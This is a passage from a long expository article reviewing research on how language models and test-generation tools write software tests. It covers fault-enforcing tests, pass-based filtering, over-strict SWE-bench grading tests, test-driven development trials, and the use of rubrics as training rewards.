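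Withholding the code also has a practical drawback. Only 57% of the tests that Zhao and colleagues obtained without the method passed on either version. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, found that showing more faulty code could even improve results. They removed the expected results from tests for 36 real bugs and asked two models to fill them in. When the models saw only the unfinished test, 41% of the completed tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code. This rose to 54% when the models also saw the whole faulty class.

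Most of that gain came from more tests compiling, with the share rising from 49% to 76%. Among the tests that compiled, the share that distinguished the two versions fell from about 83% to 70%. This isn't a clean comparison, because the tests that compile without any context may be the easier ones. The code apparently helped the models write tests that run, rather than giving them the right answer.

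Hiding the faulty code improved the tests more than warning models about possible bugs. Zhao and colleagues told models to look for mistakes in the method and then write tests as though the mistakes had been fixed. With the method still in view, 3.85% of the tests were fault-enforcing and 3.06% were fault-revealing, almost the same as without the warning. Replacing the method with a written specification worked better, even though a model had derived the specification from the faulty code.

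Having models revise tests that had failed to run made the problem worse. Over three rounds of revision, each configuration gained an average of 32 fault-enforcing tests and only 18 fault-revealing ones.

### How probable the same test becomes

Zhao and colleagues also measured directly how the code changes the probability of a given test. They used the sequence score,

S(T, C) = (1/|T|) Σ log P(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

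where T is the test, |T| is the number of tokens in it, tᵢ is its i-th token and C is the code in the prompt. P is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the code and the earlier part of the test. Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means a more probable test. Dividing by the length stops long tests from scoring badly just because they have more tokens.

The test stays the same while the code changes, so any change in the test's score must come from the code. Three open-weight models scored the tests, because developers of closed models don't give outsiders the necessary probabilities. No model scored tests written by a model from its own developer, because it might have given them higher scores for their style.

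| Scoring model | Fault-enforcing test: faulty code shown | Fault-enforcing test: corrected code shown | Fault-revealing test: faulty code shown | Fault-revealing test: corrected code shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.21 | −1.31 | −1.30 | −1.23 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | −1.59 | −1.75 | −1.75 | −1.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.29 | −2.43 | −2.50 | −2.42 |

For all three models, faulty code made fault-enforcing tests more probable and fault-revealing tests less probable. The shifts look small, between 0.07 and 0.16, because the score averages over every token. The two shipping tests for an order of 50 are identical until the final number. Suppose such a test has 20 tokens, and seeing the faulty program raises the probability of the final `5` from 0.2 to 0.8 without changing the probabilities of the other tokens. With natural logarithms, the score rises by only ln(4)/20, or about 0.07,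 even though the token that distinguishes the two tests has become four times as likely.

These scores compare faulty code with corrected code, so they don't show how likely each test would have been if the method had been hidden.

### How to count misled tests

In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 11 older models five kinds of prompt: the task description alone, the description with a correct or an incorrect program, and each program alone. A test counted as correct if the right program passed it. When models had the description and an incorrect program, 47% of their tests were correct, compared with 74% when they had the description and a correct program. The 57% improvement that Huang and colleagues report is relative, and the absolute difference is 27 percentage points.

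Their results for the task description alone average 72%. Adding a correct program therefore barely raised that figure, while adding an incorrect one lowered it by about 25 points.

The results from Huang and colleagues also qualify the finding that a task description barely helps once the model has seen the program. The share of correct tests was 47% with or without the description, but models that had it caught the fault in the program they had seen 63% of the time, against 42% without it. The studies may disagree because Huang and colleagues chose incorrect programs at random, while Konstantinou and colleagues kept the ones whose faults were hardest to catch. If a description prompts even a few correct tests, they will often expose an obvious fault.

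Zhao and colleagues dispute how Huang and colleagues measured how much faulty code misleads models. Huang and colleagues counted the tests that passed on the incorrect program, and found that 34.8% did when models had seen that program and 26.3% did when they had seen a correct one. Zhao and colleagues object that most such tests are valid, like the earlier test that expects free shipping for an order of 80. In their own data, 94% of the tests that passed on a faulty method also passed on the corrected one, and the other 6% were fault-enforcing.

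The objection rules out reading 34.8% as the share of misled tests, but the older data still contain evidence of the effect. Tests that pass on the incorrect program are either weak or fault-enforcing. Tests that pass on the correct program are either weak or fault-revealing. Subtracting one rate from the other removes the weak tests:

(passes on incorrect program) − (passes on correct program) = fault-enforcing − fault-revealing.

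For models that saw only the correct program, this gives 26.3 − 62.3 = −36.0. For models that saw only the incorrect one, it gives 34.8 − 47.0 = −12.2. The lead of fault-revealing tests over fault-enforcing ones therefore shrank by about 24 points, and weak tests can't account for that. The subtraction can't separate the effect of additional fault-enforcing tests from that of missing fault-revealing ones. That requires running each test on both versions, as Zhao and colleagues did. The same subtraction on their figures gives a shift of about 9 points. Their programs were working software with isolated bugs, so fewer tests would have touched a fault.

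The two groups also differ on whether a model's vulnerability to faulty code depends on where the code came from. Huang and colleagues found models less vulnerable to their own code. The gap in test accuracy between correct and incorrect programs was 8.5 points for programs the model had generated itself and 17.1 for programs from elsewhere. In the later experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, the drop was about the same whether the program was presented as the model's own earlier reply (12.7 points) or pasted into a fresh prompt (13.2 points).

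### Whether better models are misled more

Across their 13 configurations, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the number of fault-enforcing tests written from faulty code and the number of fault-revealing tests written from corrected code. They suggest that the models most capable of writing correct tests are also the most easily misled.

Some of this correlation arises because models that write more tests tend to write more of both kinds. Using shares instead of counts reduces it to 0.72, which is still substantial for so few configurations. Reasoning models fit the pattern. Of the tests they wrote when shown faulty code, 4.6% were fault-enforcing, compared with 2.9% for other models. They also wrote a smaller share of fault-revealing tests than the other models did.

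Other evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are misled less. Huang and colleagues found no strong relationship between how well a model writes code and how much an incorrect program misleads it. Konstantinou and colleagues saw similar losses in GPT-5 mini, which used reasoning, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which didn't. In the problem-solving experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the strongest models were the least affected. Most of the models in these experiments are now out of date, so the trend among current ones is uncertain.

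The correlation may have a simpler explanation than gullibility, since both measures depend on the skill of working out exactly what code does and writing it down as an expected value. That skill produces fault-revealing tests when the code has been corrected and fault-enforcing tests when it is faulty. A better model could avoid enforcing faults by noticing when the code conflicts with the request, but Zhao and colleagues' prompts left it to infer the request from names and surrounding code.

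## Tests kept because existing code passes them

Suppose a model writes a test from the task description without seeing the `>` in the shipping program. The test correctly expects an order of exactly 50 to ship free. Many test-generation tools run each new test on the current code and keep it only if it passes. The current code charges 5, so the test fails, and the tool either discards it or sends it back to the model for repair. Given the error "expected 0, got 5", the easiest repair is to change the 0 to a 5.

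Keeping tests because existing code passes them fits the suite to that code. This selection happens after the tests are written, so it can spoil a suite even if the test writer never saw the code.

Fault-revealing and invalid tests both fail on the faulty program, so a tool that requires a pass rejects both. It keeps only weak tests, which pass on both the faulty and the fixed program, and fault-enforcing tests, which pass only on the faulty one. An accepted test therefore cannot reveal a fault in the code the tool ran it on, however good the model is. Like a test whose expected values were copied from the program's output, it provides no evidence about the program when it passes.

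Tool builders filter tests this way because models write many tests that crash or contain wrong expected values. Without an independent source of right answers, a tool can't distinguish these bad tests from tests that fail because the code is wrong.

### What the filter throws away

In *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) counted the tests that three tools kept and rejected. They had each tool write tests from scratch for 287 faulty programs that students had written for an introductory Python course. GitHub Copilot wrote tests without running them. CoverAgent, from the company CodiumAI, discarded tests that failed and prompted the model not to write similar ones. CoverUp, a research tool, showed the model the failure and prompted it for a repair. Mathews and Nagappan then ran the tests on the student's program and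 on a correct solution.

| Tool | Fault-revealing | Invalid | Weak | Fault-enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 194 | 66 | 15 | 12 |
| CoverAgent, kept | 0 | 0 | 116 | 171 |
| CoverAgent, rejected | 470 | 1,296 | – | – |
| CoverUp, kept | 0 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| CoverUp, rejected | 400 | 235 | – | – |

About 60% of CoverAgent's finished suites and 68% of CoverUp's failed on the correct solution. CoverUp couldn't produce a passing suite for the other 196 programs. Most of the tests it rejected would have exposed the student's mistake.

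The zeros follow from the filter, but the other differences between the tools are harder to interpret. The final results are for whole suites, and a single wrong test makes a suite fail on the correct solution, so a tool that writes longer suites will look worse. Copilot may also have used a different model from the other two tools, which both ran on GPT-4o.

Discarding tests can hide a fault even if every remaining test is correct. From January 2016 to May 2019, SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, encoded the digit 1 in Morse code as four dashes, without the dot that should come first. When Mathews and Nagappan gave CoverAgent and CoverUp that code, both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1, so the faulty encoding went untested.

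The tools have changed somewhat since then, but the filter is still in use. CodiumAI is now called Qodo, and its main product is code review, according to Real Python's *Qodo*. CoverAgent was an open-source imitation of Meta's TestGen-LLM. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) reports that Meta still deploys TestGen-LLM and a newer tool, ACH, to generate tests that guard existing code against future faults. In October 2026, Charoosaei and colleagues still described the common rule as accepting a test if the existing code passes it, and they built their own generator to follow that rule.

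### Faults planted in 145 pull requests

A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer proposes to merge into a project. Charoosaei and colleagues used 145 pull requests already merged into three large Python projects: 50 from SciPy (scientific computing), 50 from Qiskit (quantum computing) and 45 from pandas (data analysis). They treated the merged code as correct and made 60,780 faulty versions of it, each with one small change such as a swapped operator, a different constant or an altered return value.

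Two filters then removed most of these versions. The first dropped any fault that the project's own tests caught, on the assumption that a developer would have noticed it before merging. For each remaining fault, the second gave a model the original and faulty functions and up to eight attempts to write a test that told them apart. If every attempt failed, the filter dropped the fault, since the change might make no observable difference. This left 17,538 faults.

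Claude Haiku 4.5 then acted as a developer's test generator. It was given the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it and the diff between them, but never the correct version. It had six turns to produce a test that passed and covered the changed lines. Ordinary tools would discard a test that still failed at the end, but Charoosaei and colleagues kept such tests to count them.

| Share of generated tests | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
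|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

An ordinary tool would have kept only the fault-enforcing and weak tests. Fault-enforcing tests made up 21% of these in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas.

Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that tools should report a failing test as a possible fault instead of discarding it. Many of these reports would be false alarms. In the table, between one in nine and one in seven of the failing tests revealed a fault, and the rest were invalid. The ratio would be worse in practice, because every program in this experiment contained a fault, and when the code is correct, every failing test is a false alarm.

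Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests, depending on the project, required the program to raise an error. In one SciPy pull request, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, and the generated test required the function to fail when called with its default settings. A person who read that test would probably wonder why the default call should fail, but the experiment simulates a developer who merges generated tests without reading them.

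To see how long such tests last, Charoosaei and colleagues put each fault back into the code as it stood after every later pull request, and reran its test on the faulty and clean versions. They followed 2,480 fault-test pairs for up to 14 months. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault. Nearly all the other pairs had dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. Only seven tests came to detect their fault, all by accident, when new code nearby crashed on it.

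This persistence is less surprising than it sounds, because a test that passes on a piece of code will normally keep passing while that code behaves the same way. The experiment restored the fault each time, and nobody tried to fix one. The result does show that ordinary work on the rest of a project rarely dislodges a fault-enforcing test. The developers' own tests would have exposed 36% of these faults at some later point in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

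In a further simulation, Charoosaei and colleagues tested how faults accumulate. They stepped through each project's history and added new faults, each with the test that enforced it, until as many as 24 were present at once. At the end, tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the faults in the code. The developers' own suites caught 14% to 30%. That range is a lower bound, because another 20% to 27% made a developer's test fail only when all the faults were present together, so nobody could tell which fault was responsible. Including those would give 34% to 57%. The researchers call the simulation a deliberately adverse stress test, not a model of how real projects accumulate faults.

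Planted faults are an imperfect substitute for real ones. Many of the fault-revealing tests had caught obvious, unrealistic faults, and the filtering kept only faults that a model could detect. Both would overstate how common fault-revealing tests are. Swapping an operator also leaves the surrounding names and comments correct, whereas a programmer who has misunderstood the task may write a comment that repeats the misunderstanding.

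By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that models that saw code with real Java bugs wrote about 1.3 fault-enforcing tests for each fault-revealing one, compared with 3.5 to 6.5 in this experiment. The difference might be due to the planted faults, the choice of model, or the six rounds of revision to make the tests pass. Charoosaei and colleagues call for experiments without the pass requirement, which would separate the effect of keeping only passing tests from the effect of seeing the code.

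### When current behavior is the right standard

Defenders of the filter can reply that these are regression tests, meant to warn developers when a later change alters what the program does. For that purpose, the current behavior is the standard, so a test that fails today is useless.

Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, accept that purpose and set out its limits. They write from experience of building such tools at Meta. They call a test that protects against future faults a hardening test, and define two grades of it:

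- A weak hardening test passes on the current version, and there is at least one possible next version on which it fails and ought to fail.
- A strong hardening test also has to be right to pass on the current version.

The shipping test that expects a fee of 5 for an order of 50 is a weak hardening test. It would correctly fail if somebody accidentally changed the fee to 9. It isn't a strong hardening test, because the fee should be 0 and the test should already be failing.

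The defense therefore holds for strong hardening tests, but it is hard to know which ones are strong. Harman and colleagues report that before a generated test joins the suite, Meta asks an engineer to confirm that it should pass. They consider this worth the extra work because a wrongly passing test gives a false sense of security. Without such a review, the defense depends on how much reason there is to trust the current behavior. A programmer reorganising code that customers have used for years has good reason to trust it. Even if some of that behavior was originally a mistake, other programs may now rely on it.

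We have much less reason to trust new behavior. Charoosaei and colleagues ran their fault-enforcing tests on the code from before each pull request, and in 99.8% of the cases they could compare, the enforced behavior was new, so the tests weren't preserving anything users had come to depend on. The same problem arises when an AI agent writes a program and then keeps only the tests that the program passes. Tests that must pass on a new version can't catch the faults that version introduces, which Harman and colleagues call the "Regression Only Trap."

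### Tests fitted to a correct solution

Selection by passing can also do harm when the program is right, because the tests it keeps may reject other correct solutions.

Benchmarks for AI coding agents have this problem on a large scale. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects and asks it to change the project's code. The tests that grade the model's work come from the pull request in which a developer resolved the issue. They fail on the old code and pass on the developer's solution, and the model doesn't see them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explained in July 2026 that developers write such tests to validate one specific change, so the tests can be too strict for other solutions.

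In one task, a diagram tool must be changed to read Python's type hints (notes in the code that state what kind of value a variable holds). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the tests for this task import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A correct solution fails unless it happens to contain a function with that name. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, give an example from Django, where a date field crashed if somebody submitted an enormous year. The only requirement in the issue is to stop the crash, but the test requires the output "0-0-0". A solution that returns the submitted values, as Django already did for other invalid dates, fails.

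The shipping program's test, which required an error message's exact wording, also has a real counterpart. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) describes a task from astropy, an astronomy library, that asks for an error telling the user which required columns are missing. The test accepts only the original developer's exact wording.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* described the original SWE-bench tests as often overly specific. In 2024, the company had software engineers review 1,699 tasks. According to *Multi-step SWE* (2026), they flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks that passed this review became SWE-bench Verified. Later audits looked for remaining problems in Verified and in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks also come from the history of real projects.

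| Audit | Tasks examined | How chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 from Verified | OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs | 35.5% enforced unstated details of the implementation, and another 18.8% tested functions nobody had asked for |
| Wang and colleagues | 500 from Verified | All tasks | 13.6% didn't match their issue, for any reason |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 500 from Verified | All tasks | 23% had over-strict tests |
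| OpenAI, July 2026 | 731 from Pro | An automated filter picked 286 for closer review | 27.4% (AI agents with a researcher's final judgment) or 34.1% (engineers) broken, for any reason |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 731 from Pro | All public tasks | 35% had over-strict tests |

OpenAI's February audit found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks were flawed, including another 5.1% with miscellaneous problems. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model kept failing, and over-strict tests are one reason models fail. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes the same point and says that estimating the overall rate would take a representative sample. The audit does set a minimum, since 35.5% of 138 is 49 tasks, or about 10% of Verified, even if all the tasks OpenAI left out were sound.

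The two audits of all 500 tasks differ mainly in what they counted. Wang and colleagues looked for mismatches between an issue and the pull request that resolved it, and put only the astropy task in their category for unstated exact wording. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task if at least one reasonable correct solution would fail, even when most developers would probably have made the choice the test required. They flagged 23% of tasks, but the tests could reject a much smaller share of correct solutions.

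Wang and colleagues also found that in 30 of the 68 mismatched tasks, the developer's change that served as the reference solution was incomplete or introduced new bugs that needed a later fix. A test that expects the same behavior as such a solution can require its faults.

Aggarwal and Hu had two language models judge each task from its description and tests. Both judges flagged 89% of the tasks that earlier human reviews had found over-strict, and 4% of the tasks with strong evidence of being fine. These were fairly clear cases, so the judges' accuracy on borderline ones is unknown. The judges didn't see the reference solution, in case it anchored them. Showing it to them in a separate trial changed 5 of 138 verdicts, while repeating the original procedure changed 6. The judges agreed with each other more often when they had seen the solution, but they weren't measurably more accurate.

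A model then loosened the over-strict requirements in Verified, and Aggarwal and Hu regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed only those tasks' grading tests. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Some of those are surely wrong, since weakening any test makes it reject fewer solutions. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed solutions passed, and most of the ones they inspected had missed a related case. The 61% is best read as an upper limit on the share of these solutions that were correct.

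A more direct measure is how often tests reject correct solutions. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. Datacurve was promoting a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, so it had an interest in that result.

Some research assumes that this error is absent. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, had project maintainers review AI-written solutions that passed Verified's tests, and it counted every solution that failed them as one that maintainers would have rejected. METR considered this fairly reasonable because people had already screened the tasks for over-strict tests. The later audits suggest that the screening missed many such tests. If so, METR's method somewhat understates how many solutions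 maintainers would accept.

The same benchmark also accepts wrong solutions. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write additional tests for Verified, and these rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 solutions that had passed the original tests. But GPT-5 could see the reference solution while writing them. Even after an automated step meant to remove any dependence on the reference, a manual inspection found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests requiring something peculiar to it, and Yu and colleagues had to correct these tests. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%. As *Patch correctness in automated program repair* notes, that figure is the proportion of tasks with such tests, not the proportion of correct solutions rejected.

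One way to avoid the problem is to test a program only through the interface the task specifies, such as its command line or file format. *Multi-step SWE* does this so that its tests don't penalise a correct solution for its internal structure.

Over-strict tests also favor models trained on the reference solution. SWE-bench draws its tasks from public projects whose code is in many models' training data. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that were almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One of them, from Django, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

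## What experiments with programmers show about testing first

In test-driven development (TDD), programmers write each test just before the code it will test. Its advocates mostly hoped for better designs and fewer defects, but TDD is also a way to write checks before the candidate exists. Researchers have run trials of it since the early 2000s.

TDD belongs to a style of working called Extreme Programming, according to *Causal Factors, Benefits and Challenges of Test-Driven Development* (2021). Programmers repeat a short cycle:

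1. Red: write a test for one small piece of behavior, run it, and watch it fail.
2. Green: write just enough code to make it pass.
3. Refactor: tidy the code without changing what it does, and run all the tests again.

The programmer in the shipping example might begin by testing that an order of 80 ships free. The test fails because `shipping_fee` doesn't exist, so they write a function that always returns 0. Next they test that an order of 20 pays a fee of 5. That fails too, and they add the line `if total > 50`. By the time they test an order of exactly 50, they have already seen the faulty `>`, because in TDD only the next piece of code is still unwritten when they write a test.

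The red step, in which a new test is supposed to fail, gives some protection here. If the programmer reads the `>` and writes down a fee of 5, the new test passes at once, which is a reason to look again. An immediate pass doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because a correct test for an order of 90 would also pass. Some test-generation tools apply the opposite rule and keep a test only if the existing code passes it.

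Seeing a test fail before the feature is written gives some evidence that the test works, because a program without the feature should fail it. If the test passes anyway, it may never call the new code, or somebody may have forgotten to include the comparison. But a missing feature is the easiest fault to catch. Before the function exists, a test fails whether it expects 5 or 0 for an order of 50, so the failure doesn't show that the expected value is right.

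Tests that a model generates from finished code often pass on their first run, so nobody has seen them fail. A programmer can deliberately break the program, check that the test fails, and undo the change. This shows that the test responds to the program's behavior, but not that its expected value is right. The test that wrongly expects a fee of 5 would also fail when the program is broken.

### Whether testing first produces better programs

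Erdogmus, Morisio and Torchiano (2005), in *On the Effectiveness of the Test-First Approach to Programming*, tried to isolate the effect of the order in which programmers write tests and code. Third-year students in Turin built a program that keeps score in bowling, adding one feature at a time. One group wrote each test before its code, while the other finished a feature and then tested it. The researchers assigned students to the groups at random after balancing them for skill, and measured quality with 105 tests that the students never saw.

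Of the 35 students who started, 24 provided usable data. Those who tested first wrote 52% more tests per hour on average than those who tested last, or 28% more without the two test-last students who wrote none. This was the only statistically significant difference between the groups, even at a lenient threshold of 10%. The test-last group's average quality was 2% higher. The test-first group delivered 28% more features per hour, but a difference that size could easily arise by chance among so few students.

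Erdogmus and colleagues describe an earlier trial by George and Williams, in which professionals using TDD produced programs of 18% higher quality than a control group. The control group was supposed to test at the end, but most of its members never did, so the trial mainly compared testing with not testing.

The same problem affects summaries of the research. Rafique and Misic (2013), in *The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity*, combined 27 studies and found that test-driven development (TDD) improved quality slightly, and more so in industrial studies and for bigger tasks. But Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues (2016), in *An External Replication on the Effects of Test-driven Development*, point out that the result for academic studies depended on what TDD was compared with. TDD improved quality by 24% compared with waterfall development, in which programmers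 test only when the whole system is finished. It reduced quality by 13% compared with iterative test-last development, in which they test each small piece after writing it.

Only the second comparison is much use for judging the effect of order, and few studies make it. *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020) lists 36 earlier studies, with results ranging from 39% lower quality under TDD to 267% higher. Five used iterative test-last development as the control, and four of those gave figures of −3%, −3%, +2.5% and +96%. The +96% came from a case study, where researchers have less control over other differences between the groups.

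Santos and colleagues then ran 12 experiments of their own, with 411 participants at eight universities and four companies. Each compared TDD with iterative test-last development and measured quality as the percentage of hidden tests that a program passed. Participants did slightly better when they tested last, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Quality dropped more under TDD for professionals than for students.

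None of the participants had used TDD before, so these results concern beginners. In the company experiments, everyone learned iterative testing on the first day and TDD on the last, because the experiments were part of training courses. The researchers found no sign that this order affected the comparison.

The trial by Fucci and colleagues repeated a University of Oulu experiment with 58 students, which had found almost no link between method and quality (a correlation of 0.04). In the repeat, 21 graduate students at the University of Basilicata used both methods, with a different task for each. Researchers in Madrid extracted the measurements without knowing the hypotheses, and others in London analysed them with the names of the methods and measures hidden.

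Quality again hardly differed between the methods, with a Cliff's delta of −0.07. Cliff's delta is the probability that a score from one group exceeds a score from the other, minus the probability of the reverse, so it runs from −1 to 1. The 95% confidence interval extended to about 0.3 in one direction and 0.4 in the other, so either method could still have a useful advantage.

The London analysts also noticed that which method appeared better depended on which one a student had used first. Every student had programmed a Mars rover on the first day and the bowling scorer on the second. If the bowling task was easier, whichever method a student used second would look better. Fucci and colleagues also suspected that the tasks had affected the results, but couldn't separate that effect from the effect of the sequence.

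### Small steps and test order

TDD makes programmers work in small steps as well as test first, and either could be responsible for its benefits. Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016), in *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, separated the two using recordings of 39 professionals at two companies. A plugin in the programmers' editor divided their work into cycles, each ending when all the tests passed. For each of 82 completed tasks, the researchers calculated:

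- the typical length of a cycle
- how much the length varied
- the share of cycles in which a test came first
- the share spent refactoring.

The researchers related these factors to the quality of the finished program and used Akaike's criterion to drop any that didn't improve the model enough to justify the added complexity. This removed test order but kept cycle length. Shortening the typical cycle from about 50 minutes to 8 was associated with a gain of 14 points on a 100-point quality scale. The researchers suggest that the benefits credited to testing first may come from working in short, steady steps instead.

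That explanation is plausible, but the data don't rule out an effect of order. The correlation between testing first and quality was 0.12. With 82 observations, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.3, even if the observations are treated as independent, which they weren't. The top of that range is at least as strong as the correlation with cycle length, which was about 0.25 in magnitude. Nobody assigned programmers to long or short cycles, so the better programmers may have worked in shorter ones. The whole model explained only 12% of the variation in quality.

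Many participants also tested first only some of the time. The researchers had assigned TDD to about three-quarters of the tasks, yet on average only 33% of the cycles were test-first. (The figure can't normally reach 100%, because refactoring cycles count in the total.)

### How a real effect could go unnoticed

These trials mostly measured finished programs, which a fitted test affects only indirectly. For the effect to show, the programmer has to make a mistake, copy it into a test that would otherwise have caught it, and leave it in place until the researchers' tests find it. Many programs will contain no such mistake, and when one does, the programmer can still find it by running the program and looking at its output.

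The effect would be hard to detect, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose untested programs fail 40% of the hidden tests, and testing first lets programmers catch and fix an additional 11% of those failures, which is the gap Konstantinou and colleagues found between language models that hadn't seen the code and models that had. Quality would then rise by 4.4 points. In the recordings of professionals, quality varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 19 points. A trial would need about 300 programmers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. It would need fewer if everyone used both methods, but 20 or 24 would probably still not be enough.

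The tasks may have made the effect even smaller. In the Oulu experiment, the description of each bowling feature included an example input and its expected output. Someone who tested last could take the expected value from the description, so they had less reason to consult the code. The professionals' bowling task had similar examples. By contrast, the shop's programmer has to work out the fee for an order of 50 from the words "50 or more".

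Testing first also leaves the same person writing both the code and the tests, so it doesn't prevent shared errors. Programmers can still plan the code before they write the test, especially in experiments like that of Fucci and colleagues, where they knew all the required features in advance. The plugin could record that a test came first, but not what code the programmer already had in mind. The trials therefore compare writing tests before typing the code with writing them afterward. Testing first in this sense is a much weaker intervention than having somebody who never sees the code write the tests.

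*Relevant information in TDD experiment reporting* (2024) suggests that some disagreements between trials come from the acceptance tests researchers use to measure quality.

### Comparing the tests themselves

A few researchers have examined the participants' tests. *Impact of test-driven development on productivity, code and tests* describes two years of controlled experiments that measured code coverage, mutation score and the quality of the programs. To find a mutation score, a tool makes many small changes to a program and counts how many cause a test to fail. The experiments showed no statistically significant differences between test-driven development and iterative test-last development. In an experiment with 22 students, Madeyski also found no significant difference in coverage or mutation score.

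Neither coverage nor mutation score can identify a fitted test. Coverage does not depend on expected values, and a wrong expected value can even raise the mutation score. Suppose the shipping program still contains its faulty `>`, and a test wrongly requires a fee of 5 for an order of 50. The mutation tool might replace `>` with `>=`, which repairs the program. The test then fails, and the tool counts the failure as a caught fault.

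Čaušević, Punnekkat and Sundmark used a more informative method in *Quality of Testing in Test Driven Development*. They had 14 master's students write a bowling scorer, half testing first and half testing last. All the programs had the same interface, so the researchers could run every student's tests on every student's program. A test that repeats its author's mistake will pass on the author's program, but it should fail on a program without that mistake.

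Run this way, the test-first group's tests produced 284 failures and the test-last group's produced 290. Failures varied widely between students, and one student's tests accounted for 144 of the test-first group's total. The median per student was 17 failures in the test-first group and 31 in the test-last group.

The results for the programs are similarly unstable. Programs from the test-first group passed an average of 84% of all the students' tests, against 78% for the test-last group, which Čaušević and colleagues take as a sign that TDD improves code. But the median was higher in the test-last group, at 89% against 80%. With only seven students in each group, one or two people can change which method appears better.

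The researchers also found seven tests with a wrong expected result, five from students who had tested last and two from students who had tested first. We would expect this pattern if seeing the program first affected the tests, but seven tests are far too few to establish a difference, and the researchers don't report whether the wrong results matched the output of the students' own programs. Čaušević and colleagues removed all seven before comparing the groups, which was sensible for counting defects but excluded the tests most likely to have been fitted to the programs.

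### Positive test bias

Testers can also miss faults because of the inputs they choose. Positive test bias is the habit of checking that a program does what it should while neglecting cases that might make it fail. A tester with this habit would try the shipping program with orders of 80 and 20, but not with a negative total or a word instead of a number.

*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which testers of varying expertise tended to try only the functions that the specification explicitly described. Greater expertise and a more complete specification reduced this bias but didn't remove it.

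Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) studied these factors further in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, and also varied whether the program contained errors. They found the bias in every condition, and errors in the program sometimes made it stronger. They then asked testers to think aloud, and the testers' comments supported the idea that the specification determines which hypotheses people think of testing.

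Hiding the code can't be expected to remove a bias that comes from the specification, and it might make the bias worse, since code can draw attention to cases the specification leaves out. TDD may add to the problem because each new test describes the next thing the program should do. In the experiment by Čaušević and colleagues, 29% of the test-first group's tests covered behavior the requirements didn't mention, compared with 36% in the other group. The difference is in the expected direction but small.

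Čaušević and colleagues call these negative tests and consider them especially valuable. Negative tests made up a third of all the tests (71 of 217) but produced 61% of the failures (348 of 574). In the test-first group, they accounted for 65% of the researchers' score for test quality.

That score is a doubtful measure, because a test can earn points by being too strict as well as by finding a fault. Each time a test failed on a student's program, it earned points equal to the share of all the tests that the program passed. Failing on a good program therefore earned more than failing on a bad one, and a test that wrongly rejected every good program would score very well. Removing tests with wrong expected results helps only where there is an agreed right answer. If the requirements don't cover a negative number of pins, one student's program might raise an error and another's might return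 zero. A test that requires either result will fail on the other student's program.

Tests of stated requirements are less open to this objection. The test-first group wrote 72 of them, which produced 123 failures (1.7 per test), and the test-last group wrote 74, which produced 103 (1.4 per test). The test-last group's tests therefore found fewer faults in other people's programs, as we would expect if people who test last copy their own mistakes into their tests. But the prolific student in the test-first group could account for the whole difference.

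## Rubrics written from the task and rubrics written from the answers

A tester can look up the fee for an order of 50, but no task description gives the expected result for a help page or a diagnosis, so the rubric writer has to decide what counts. They can reason from the task description alone, which gives a task-derived rubric, or read some answers and note how they differ, which gives an answer-derived one. Researchers now have models write both kinds by the tens of thousands, because rubrics are now used to train AI models as well as test them.

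### How a rubric becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model answers the same instruction several times, and training makes the answers with higher scores, or rewards, more likely. A program can check the answer to a sum, but open-ended instructions need another source of scores. One source is a rubric, a set of criteria that one model (the generator) writes for each instruction and a judge applies to every answer. In a simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), the scores only decide which of two answers the model should learn to prefer.

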